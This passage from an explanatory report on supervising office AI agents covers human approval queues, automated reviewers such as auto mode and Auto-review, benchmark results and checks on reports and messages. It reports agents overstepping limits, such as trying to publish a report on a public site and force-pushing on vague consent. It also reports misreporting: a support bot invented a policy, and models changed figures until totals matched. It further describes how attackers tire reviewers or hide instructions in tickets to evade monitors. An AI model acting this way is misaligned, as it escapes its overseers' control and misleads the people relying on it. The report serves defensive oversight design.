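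Software should copy the recipient, text and attachment from the stored tool call into the approval request. NinjaCat shows the reviewer a plain-language summary of the proposed action, which is easier to read than a list of parameters. But if a model writes such a summary, an instruction hidden in a ticket could make a harmful action sound routine. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in machine output. Showing the exact parameters alongside the summary reduces this risk. The permission layer must also execute exactly what the reviewer saw, so any later change to the text should cancel the approval.

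The reason for holding the reply directs the reviewer's attention to the return deadline and may draw it away from everything else. A reviewer who corrects the date may not notice that the wrong file is attached. Listing the attachment on its own line helps a little.

Reviewers need a real option to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. A single "Deny" button doesn't show which the reviewer means. Suppose a reviewer turns down a refund of 98 euros. If the amount is wrong, the agent should correct it and ask again. If the customer isn't entitled to a refund, the agent must not try again with 49 euros, and the permission layer should block further refunds on that order.

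They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A company that drops the approval step after 200 approvals in a row may be relying on the approvals of someone who had stopped reading the requests.

Reviewers' incentives also affect what they approve. If the company measures support staff by how many tickets they close per hour, every refusal lowers their score, and most will learn to approve.

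### How much one person can review

Suppose a larger company's customer agent writes 400 replies a day. A reviewer needs about two minutes to read each reply with its ticket and order, so reviewing them all would take over 13 hours. If the company holds only the riskiest 15 percent for approval, the reviewer reads 60 replies in two hours.

Whether this is safer depends on how well the company picks the 60. A reply can be stopped only if the system holds it and the reviewer then refuses it:

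share of bad replies stopped = share held × share of those that the reviewer refuses

The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. Eight of the 400 replies contain a serious mistake. A reviewer with a short queue rejects 60 percent of the bad replies, and a tired reviewer with a long queue rejects 20 percent.

| What the company reviews | Staff time per day | Bad replies a reviewer sees | Bad replies stopped, on average |
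|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, split between two employees | 13 h 20 min | 8 | 1.6 |
| All 400, split between seven employees | 13 h 20 min | 8 | 4.8 |
| The riskiest 60, including six of the eight bad ones | 2 h | 6 | 3.6 |
| A random 60 | 2 h | 1.2 | 0.7 |

On these assumptions, holding well-chosen replies for review stops more than twice as many bad replies as having two tired reviewers check everything, and it takes less than a sixth of the time. The held replies must include more than a third of the bad ones (0.2 ÷ 0.6) to do better than the tired reviewers, and a random sample would include far fewer. The safest option, if the company can afford it, is to split all 400 replies among seven people who each review for about two hours. Holding only the riskiest 60 instead saves more than 11 hours and lets about one more bad reply through each day.

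Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the same problem with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through. Under the best setting, the reviewer received 72 percent of the actions, and 22 percent of the dangerous ones got through.

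Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about real people. It does show why a company should measure how many replies its own staff can review before they start missing mistakes.

The Singapore Consensus reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. In their responses, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness. All three companies sell agents, which are more attractive when they interrupt people less, but their argument is consistent with the arithmetic as long as the right actions are selected for approval.

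An attacker can also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, and a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. An AI agent that replies to customers is an easy target, since anyone can open 50 tickets about late parcels. Limiting how many replies per customer can await approval helps only if the attacker uses one account, so the company should also swap in fresh reviewers when the queue suddenly grows.

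The permission layer's log can show whether reviewers have time to read. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, and each action they judged could be described in one sentence. At that pace, an employee would get through all 400 replies in 53 minutes. If the log shows a time close to that, the employee can't have compared the replies with the tickets.

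## Using a second model to approve or block actions

An automated reviewer is a second model that reads each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. It avoids the fatigue that human reviewers develop over many requests, and it can work when no employee is available. It can also interpret an instruction's meaning, which a written rule can't. But the reviewer is also a language model, so it can misread an instruction just as the agent can.

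The best-documented automated reviewer is auto mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic published its design in March 2026. Most of the measurements are Anthropic's own and concern programming, so they are better evidence of how such a reviewer works than of how well it would handle refunds.

### How auto mode decides

When Claude Code proposes a tool call, ordinary software first checks whether the tool is on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search for text. Calls to the listed tools go ahead without review. Other routine work that a programmer can easily check and undo also skips review, as does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, because a rule that allows every shell command would let the riskiest commands skip review.

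The remaining calls go to the reviewer, which works in two stages. First, the model acts as a quick filter, answering only "block" or "allow", and is told to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action goes ahead. If it answers "block", the model judges the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides. Most actions pass the filter, so Anthropic pays for the slower reasoning only on the rest.

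The reviewer's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do, even if the command looks harmless. It compares the action with more than 20 descriptions of actions to block, such as sending internal data outside the company, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. The question "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it. A company can change the lists of trusted systems, actions to block and exceptions.

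If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. Anthropic's system stops the agent and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the run ends, so a company that used this design for its Friday report would need an alert for when the report doesn't arrive.

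### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote, because an agent that oversteps can also write a convincing justification, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and the reviewer might believe it.

Software also removes tool results from what the reviewer sees, since hidden instructions usually arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside website, the reviewer sees the agent's request to send them, which the user didn't ask for, but not the file. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

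When Anthropic also let the reviewer read the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on actions that overstepped. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where a value came from. If the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for protection against hidden instructions.

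The drawback would be greater for the customer agent. Suppose an employee tells the agent to handle today's tickets, and it requests a refund of 45 euros for order 7731. Without the ticket and the order, the reviewer can't tell whether the customer was owed 45 euros or 4.50, so it would miss many target errors. But if the reviewer reads the whole ticket, it also reads any instructions hidden there. A reasonable compromise is for software to give the reviewer a few fields from the order record, such as the price and the customer number, but not the customer's own text.

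The company also has to decide whose messages count as the user's. In Claude Code, the user is a programmer who is entitled to give the agent orders. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode by instructing the agent, in the user's message, to make particular tool calls, and auto mode allowed every call. In a customer chat, the person typing is the customer, so a reviewer that treated the chat as the user's instructions would count a refund as authorized because the customer had asked for it. A customer agent's authority to give refunds has to come from the company's refund policy.

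Sub-agents create a similar problem, because a sub-agent's instructions come from the main agent and look like a user's orders. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user wanted. This check is meant to catch cases like the hidden payment request in the earlier invoice example. The reviewer also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results come back, and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

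### Why agents overstep

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the reviewer blocked it. A reporting agent that can't post to the management channel could likewise look for somewhere else to post.

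The second is a mistake about what an action affects. A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The customer agent would make the same mistake if two customers were called Novak and it cancelled the wrong one's order.

The third reason is injected instructions, and the fourth is a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote in its March article that it didn't see misalignment in practice, though it tests each model for it.

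Auto mode's reviewer doesn't have to identify which reason applies, because the remedy is always to block the action. Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. The reviewer isn't meant to catch content errors, such as a wrong sales figure in a report, which an agent can make while doing exactly what it was told.

### The first published results

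Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from employees' work, which were used to measure how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| What Anthropic measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
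|---|---|---|
| False block rate on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it more than doubles the misses. That is reasonable for a programmer who can undo most mistakes. For messages to customers, a company might prefer to have an employee review whatever the first-stage filter flags. If the filter wrongly flagged the customer agent's 260 daily replies at the same rate as coding actions, the employee would read about 22 harmless replies each day.

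The 17 percent miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. This interval reflects only random variation and does not account for the fact that the sample includes only overstepping that somebody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

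In an office, an agent or its reviewer could easily assume more permission than someone gave. For example, an employee writes "please sort out Ms Keller's complaint", and the agent refunds her whole order. Or a manager approves a refund of 80 euros, and the reviewer later treats that as consent for another customer's refund. A company can prevent the second mistake without a better model. If the permission layer stores each approval with its customer, order and amount, ordinary software can check whether that approval covers the new refund.

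*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate of 81 percent in an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous programming tasks. Anthropic advises against using its auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

False blocks can easily outnumber correct ones, because most actions are harmless. In March, the false block rate was 0.4 percent and the miss rate was 17 percent. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At those rates, the reviewer blocks about 17 of the dangerous actions and lets about 3 through. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,980 harmless ones.

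| Dangerous actions among 10,000 | Rightly blocked | Let through | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 40 | 4% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 29% |
| 200 | 166 | 34 | 39 | 81% |

The figure of 20 is an assumption, and few companies know their own number. The second model could let through 2 to 6 of those 20, based on the confidence interval for the miss rate.

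The customer agent takes about 305 write actions a day, so it would reach 10,000 in 33 days. If an automated reviewer checked them all and the coding rates applied, an employee would see one or two blocks a day, about seven in ten of them mistaken, and a dangerous action would get through about every ten days. With so many mistaken blocks, the employee may start overriding them without looking, which would bring back the fatigue that the reviewer was supposed to relieve.

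The share of sessions with a block doesn't by itself show whether a reviewer is useful, because the chance of a false block grows with the number of actions. At a false block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that figure, so Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocks to learn whether they are useful.

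### The results from August 2026

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands, and this rate didn't change with the length of the session. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't test the kind of case that caused most of the misses in March, where the question was whether the user had agreed.

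Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

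The difference is large, but the reviewer may not have caused all of it. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work. The grading may also favour auto mode if the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the reviewer, because it would then overlook some of the harm that the reviewer let through. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions end in harm.

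Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides better evidence that Anthropic can improve the reviewer. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer against them, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7 percent isn't an estimate for everyday work.

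Anthropic has also added "hard denies", categories of action that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. Sending code or passwords outside the company is one, and a company can add others, such as sending payroll data by email. Hard denies address mistaken consent because the user's consent no longer counts. But the reviewer still has to recognize that an action belongs to the category, so a hard deny is less certain to work than an action rule that blocks the email tool from attaching payroll files.

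### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable reviewer for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can edit certain files but can't use the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses the action. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer only answers requests that would otherwise go to a person, so a user who has turned approvals off gets no review.

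OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The illustration doesn't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

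In artificial tests, Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions. It approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It may have been right to block some of the other 0.9 percent, since people sometimes approve requests they should refuse. Auto mode caught 83 percent of overeager actions, but Auto-review isn't necessarily better, because auto mode was tested on real cases, which may be harder to recognize than invented ones.

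Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, using 72 attacks with hidden instructions, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer at all, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. Without Auto-review, 19.03 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so that reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

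Trębacz and colleagues warn that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't guarantee security. It also wouldn't reliably stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look routine.

A customer agent would gain less from this design. Codex did 93 percent of its work inside the sandbox, where mistakes are contained. A customer agent can also read tickets and draft text in a sandbox, but every reply and refund takes effect outside it, so the reviewer would have to judge nearly every action that matters.

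### Email, payments and other office work

Automated reviewers are spreading beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before their default changes. Anthropic's guide to Claude in Chrome describes three settings: a person approves each action, an automated check reviews it, or actions run without review. The automated check was already the default in the side panel for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic's published test data covers only Claude Code.

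Sharma and colleagues ran the test closest to office work. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks also used to test CaMeL. For each task, their software proposed tool calls that the task didn't need and recorded whether the safeguard would allow them. In one task, a landlord's letter raises the rent, and the agent has to change a standing order to 1,200. Auto mode allowed that change and blocked changes to 0 or 0.01.

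Overall, auto mode allowed 30.1 percent of the unneeded calls (confidence interval 26.1 to 34.4 percent). The percentage is weighted by harm, so an irreversible payment counts 27 times as much as an unneeded calendar lookup. The researchers tested four other safeguards with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, making the decisions.

| Safeguard | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
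|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |

Auto mode interfered least with legitimate calls and allowed the most unneeded ones. Permission Assistant, a research system, is the most useful comparison because it is also a model that judges one call at a time. Much of the gap between them probably comes from what each model checks. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would permit a call, while auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A needless transfer between two familiar accounts may not look dangerous, but a finance department would still want to stop it. A company that sets up its own reviewer should therefore have it check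 whether the task requires the action.

The 30.1 percent isn't a miss rate for real mistakes, because the software proposed the calls and an agent might never attempt most of them. The result doesn't come mainly from harmless reads, however, since the share was still about 28 percent when the researchers tripled the weight of the most harmful calls. In 73 percent of the tests, the researchers judged for themselves whether a call was needed, and AgentDojo's built-in checks confirmed the rest. They also gave auto mode each call without the steps that would normally come before it, so auto mode had less context than in real use.

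AgentDojo tests agents on personal-assistant tasks. None of the tests described here used an agent that answers a company's customers or prepares its financial reports, so a company can't assume their miss rates apply to either kind of work.

Some experienced users don't let the reviewer approve messages. Vorwerck reports that Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. He doesn't want Claude to act on his behalf when he communicates with another person. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro also switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Their reluctance to use auto mode for messages is more notable because Anthropic chose these customers to promote it.

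### Checking the effect before it becomes final

A reviewer that reads only the tool call can't judge an action whose effect depends on something outside that call, such as an earlier request to "process the March refund list". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in programming, where the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another.

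The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. Software records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to contact another computer. A model compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for. Caper keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the model refused.

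Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same command, and Caper blocked 1 percent of those. The comparison included auto mode, but with another company's model as the reviewer, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's product. The researchers also built the tasks themselves, around the weakness that Caper addresses.

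Caper can't take back an email or a payment, because its rollback works only for changes inside the isolated copy. A company can still use the idea by having its software prepare the whole action without carrying it out. For the March refunds, the payment system would list the customers, orders and amounts for the reviewer to judge. For a message to a group of customers, the mail system would first replace the group's name with the customers' addresses, so the reviewer can tell whether "northern customers" means 40 people or 40,000.

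## Catching wrong content in reports and messages the agent may send

A preview that lists 40 recipients shows the reviewer who will get a message, but not whether the delivery date in it is right. Limits on access don't help with that either. Suppose the customer agent could make either of these tool calls:

```
send_reply(ticket=4417, text="You have 30 days to return the lamp.")
send_reply(ticket=4417, text="You have 60 days to return the lamp.")
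```

Both replies use a permitted tool, concern the right ticket and go to the right customer, so the permission layer lets them through, even though the company's policy allows 30 days for returns and the second reply promises 60. The reporting agent likewise has permission to post its summary whether the growth figure is 5 percent or 8. To find a content error, somebody has to compare the text with a separate source, such as the sales tables or the returns policy.

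### How often agents get the accounts wrong

The test closest to the month-end agent's work is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Mercor and the finance software company Ramp. It tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The models had to reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain variances and calculate accruals (costs incurred that month but not yet billed). For a typical task, the model has to find the seven or eight files it needs. Accountants wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task.

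The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5 percent. Each model tried every task eight times. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

These results, from July 2026, understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping. The researchers chose tasks on which three strong models had scored badly, and they left out tasks in which an accountant would stop to ask a colleague. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the failure rate. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models, and none came from misusing a tool. In most, the model found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. For example, Claude Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's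 written authorization and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier stage of the work. Six models wrote journal entries from invoices, bank statements and contracts, then drew up a balance sheet. The best, GPT-5, got 46 percent of the balance sheets exactly right. All six are weaker than the leaders in Mercor's test.

The researchers also had software calculate a second balance sheet from each model's own entries. For DeepSeek Chat, the software's balance sheet was right in 47 percent of cases and the model's in 7 percent. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. These models often made the right entries but added them up wrongly, a mistake that a company can prevent with a spreadsheet formula.

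Errors can also build up when an agent keeps editing the same file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger, so any difference is an error the model introduced.

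The researchers ran 19 models through 20 such edits on documents from 52 fields of work. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter of the content on average. After the first two edits, they had preserved 94 to 97 percent, so a short trial would have made them look much safer. Most of the damage came from a few large failures, each of which removed at least a tenth of the score at once. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

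All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells agents for office work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a deliberate stress test with a simple agent, and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work between steps. That is plausible, although the note gives no figures for such systems. The reporting agent can avoid most of the problem by building each Friday's summary from the tables instead of editing last week's file.

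### How often customer agents follow the policy

The best-known test of customer service agents is τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. A second model plays a customer, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem with its tools while following a written policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes the original version, which has airline and retail tasks, only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain certain required information. Software checks for this information by matching text.

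This scoring is much better at finding wrong actions than wrong statements. An agent that cancels the right order but also promises a voucher that doesn't exist could pass, because the software checks for missing information but not for false additions.

The older tasks have also become too easy to separate good agents from better ones. The top score on the telecom tasks added in 2025 is now 99.1 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom*, so Sierra added a harder set in March 2026, in which the agent works for a bank. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* describes a collection of 698 documents on products and internal procedures. An average task requires about 19 of them. In one task, the customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to handle the requests in the right order because the two policies interact, and it must reject a later claim by the customer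 that contradicts the policy.

When Sierra released the banking tasks, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5 percent of them on the first attempt. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent, but passed only 20.6 percent of the tasks in all four attempts. The newest scores are from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, whose *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first on 1 December 2026 with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 percent and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5 percent.

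Even the best agents therefore fail about half of these tasks. Most support tickets are simpler, so a company whose customers mainly ask about late parcels should expect far fewer failures. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the agent the relevant documents directly, the best score in March was still about 40 percent. Sierra also reports that many models took the right action and then did something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card.

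All of these scores are best treated as approximate. *Lost in Simulation* argues that models playing customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of the original version, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces corrections to the older tasks.

Other tests account for rule-breaking more directly. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 tasks in finance, sales, support and other departments. The agent gets credit only for what it achieves without violating a guardrail.

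*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) extended tests of customer management to check whether an agent notices that a request would disclose sensitive data. The leading agents of early 2025 completed about 58 percent of single-request tasks and about 35 percent of those that required a conversation. They showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless the developer's instructions mentioned it, and such instructions often made them worse at their tasks. Newer models should do better, but a company still has good reason to keep confidential data out of the agent's reach instead of relying on the agent to protect it.

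### An invented policy and invented references

In April 2025, some users of the code editor Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. According to Ars Technica, one of them emailed the company's support address, and a bot named "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The company had no such policy, and the logouts were caused by a technical change meant to make logins more secure. Other users read about the reply online and announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologized, and the company began labelling the bot's emails.

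The bot was allowed to answer that question, and its answer went to the right person. A check that blocked claims with no support in the company's written policies would have stopped the reply. Checking only for contradictions might have let it through, because a company rarely writes down that customers may use two computers.

In the second case, the Australian government had paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for a report reviewing a computer system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and published a corrected version, which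 disclosed that the firm had used a language model from OpenAI. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

People at Deloitte were responsible for this report, so it isn't an example of an agent working alone, but the check that would have caught its errors also works on an agent's report. Software can look up each reference in a library catalogue and search the text of the judgment for the quoted words, which exposes an invented source within seconds. Somebody still has to read the real sources to see whether they support the sentences that cite them.

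### Checking a report

The first check on a financial report is to have ordinary software recalculate its totals, as an action rule can require.

Tumpati and colleagues tested a version of this. Their software compared each section of a model's balance sheet with the amount its journal entries implied and sent the model any differences, such as current assets of $48,500 on the balance sheet but $51,300 according to the entries. The model could then revise once. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested.

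The feedback also made the models less likely to report contradictions between documents. In test cases where reporting a contradiction was the right response, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 52 percentage points less often after the feedback, and Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often. A model that is told only that two numbers disagree tends to change one of them until they match. A company should therefore look for contradictory documents before it asks the agent to correct its totals, and an accountant should see every entry the agent changed to make the totals agree.

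Accountants also use control totals, which are counts and sums taken from the source before processing and compared with the result afterwards. If the payment system lists 412 refunds worth 18,540 euros and the agent's working file contains 411, the agent has lost one. OpenAI's month-end agent puts control totals in its workpapers for the reviewer. Control totals are most useful if they come straight from the source system, because an agent that has read only 411 refunds and counts them itself will get a total of 411, which matches its file despite the missing refund.

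A more thorough check is to reconcile the report with the ledger, the company's central record of its accounts. The software matches items in the two, lists any that appear in only one and requires an explanation or correction for each. This finds amounts that the agent missed or counted twice, but not errors that affect the report and the ledger equally.

Benchek and colleagues give the example of a law firm that pays some costs on behalf of its clients and should record them as money the clients owe it. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the list of these costs with the ledger, found zero in both and reported that they agreed. But someone had booked $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as the firm's own expense, so the fees were missing from both records. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document that showed how to treat them, and it took the matching zeros as evidence that nothing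 was wrong.

The company can also require a link from each figure to its source, such as a table, a database query or an invoice. Software then opens the source and checks that the number is there. Preferably, the link doesn't depend on the model's memory. In the *FinBalance* tests, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52 percent of the entries it booked to the right accounts with the right amounts. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this share by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26 points. The reporting agent's software can avoid the problem by recording which query returned each number and adding the link automatically.

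Finally, software can flag unusual changes, such as a figure that differs by more than 10 percent from the previous week's. This check takes little effort because it needs no second source, but it misses any error that leaves the figure within its normal range. It will also flag real changes, such as a busy week before Christmas. The software should therefore send a flagged figure to an accountant rather than block the report.

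### A refund missing from the revenue total

Suppose the reporting agent has to report weekly revenue, which the company defines as sales minus refunds. The three regions sold goods for 42,000, 35,000 and 23,000 euros, and one business customer got a 6,000 euro refund for a returned order. Revenue was therefore 94,000 euros. The agent reads the sales table, omits the refund and reports 100,000 euros.

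Last week's revenue was 96,000 euros, so the summary tells managers that revenue grew by 4.2 percent when it actually fell by 2.1 percent.

| Check | What it compares | Does it notice the missing refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | The sum of the three regions with the stated total | No, both are 100,000 |
| Control total for sales | The sales in the source system with those in the agent's working file | No, the agent read every sale |
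| Source link | Each regional figure with the sales table | No, the table contains all three figures |
| Change from last week | 100,000 with 96,000, with a limit of 10 percent | No, the change is too small |
| Control total for refunds | The refunds in the payment system with those in the working file | Yes, 6,000 against nothing |
| Usual level of refunds | This week's refunds with the normal 3 to 7 percent of sales | Yes, the report contains none |
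| Ledger | The stated revenue with the revenue accounts | Yes, if the ledger already includes the refund |

The checks that miss the omission all use the sales table, which is correct. A check can catch it only if it uses refund data from elsewhere or at least requires that refunds be included. The source link can serve as such a check if the company stores its definition of revenue as a formula with two required sources, sales and refunds. The software would then reject a revenue figure that links to the sales table but not to the refunds.

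The ledger is not always dependable here. If the company paid the refund on Friday and the accountants book it on Monday, the ledger also shows 100,000 euros when the agent posts its summary. The same happens if a clerk has booked the refund as a marketing expense, and waiting until Monday doesn't fix that. In either case, the payment system would show that 6,000 euros went back to a customer.

An accountant who knows that the customer returned the order might spot the mistake without any of these checks, but nothing in the summary would prompt other readers to ask whether the order was returned.

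### Checking a message

Customer replies seldom contain totals to recalculate, so the company has to check the statements in them. For commitments, the agent can insert approved sentences from the company's fixed replies. For example, the agent picks the approved sentence on return deadlines, software fills in the date, and the agent writes the rest, such as an apology for the delay.

The agent may still add a promise of its own in the free part, which therefore needs a check against the policy.

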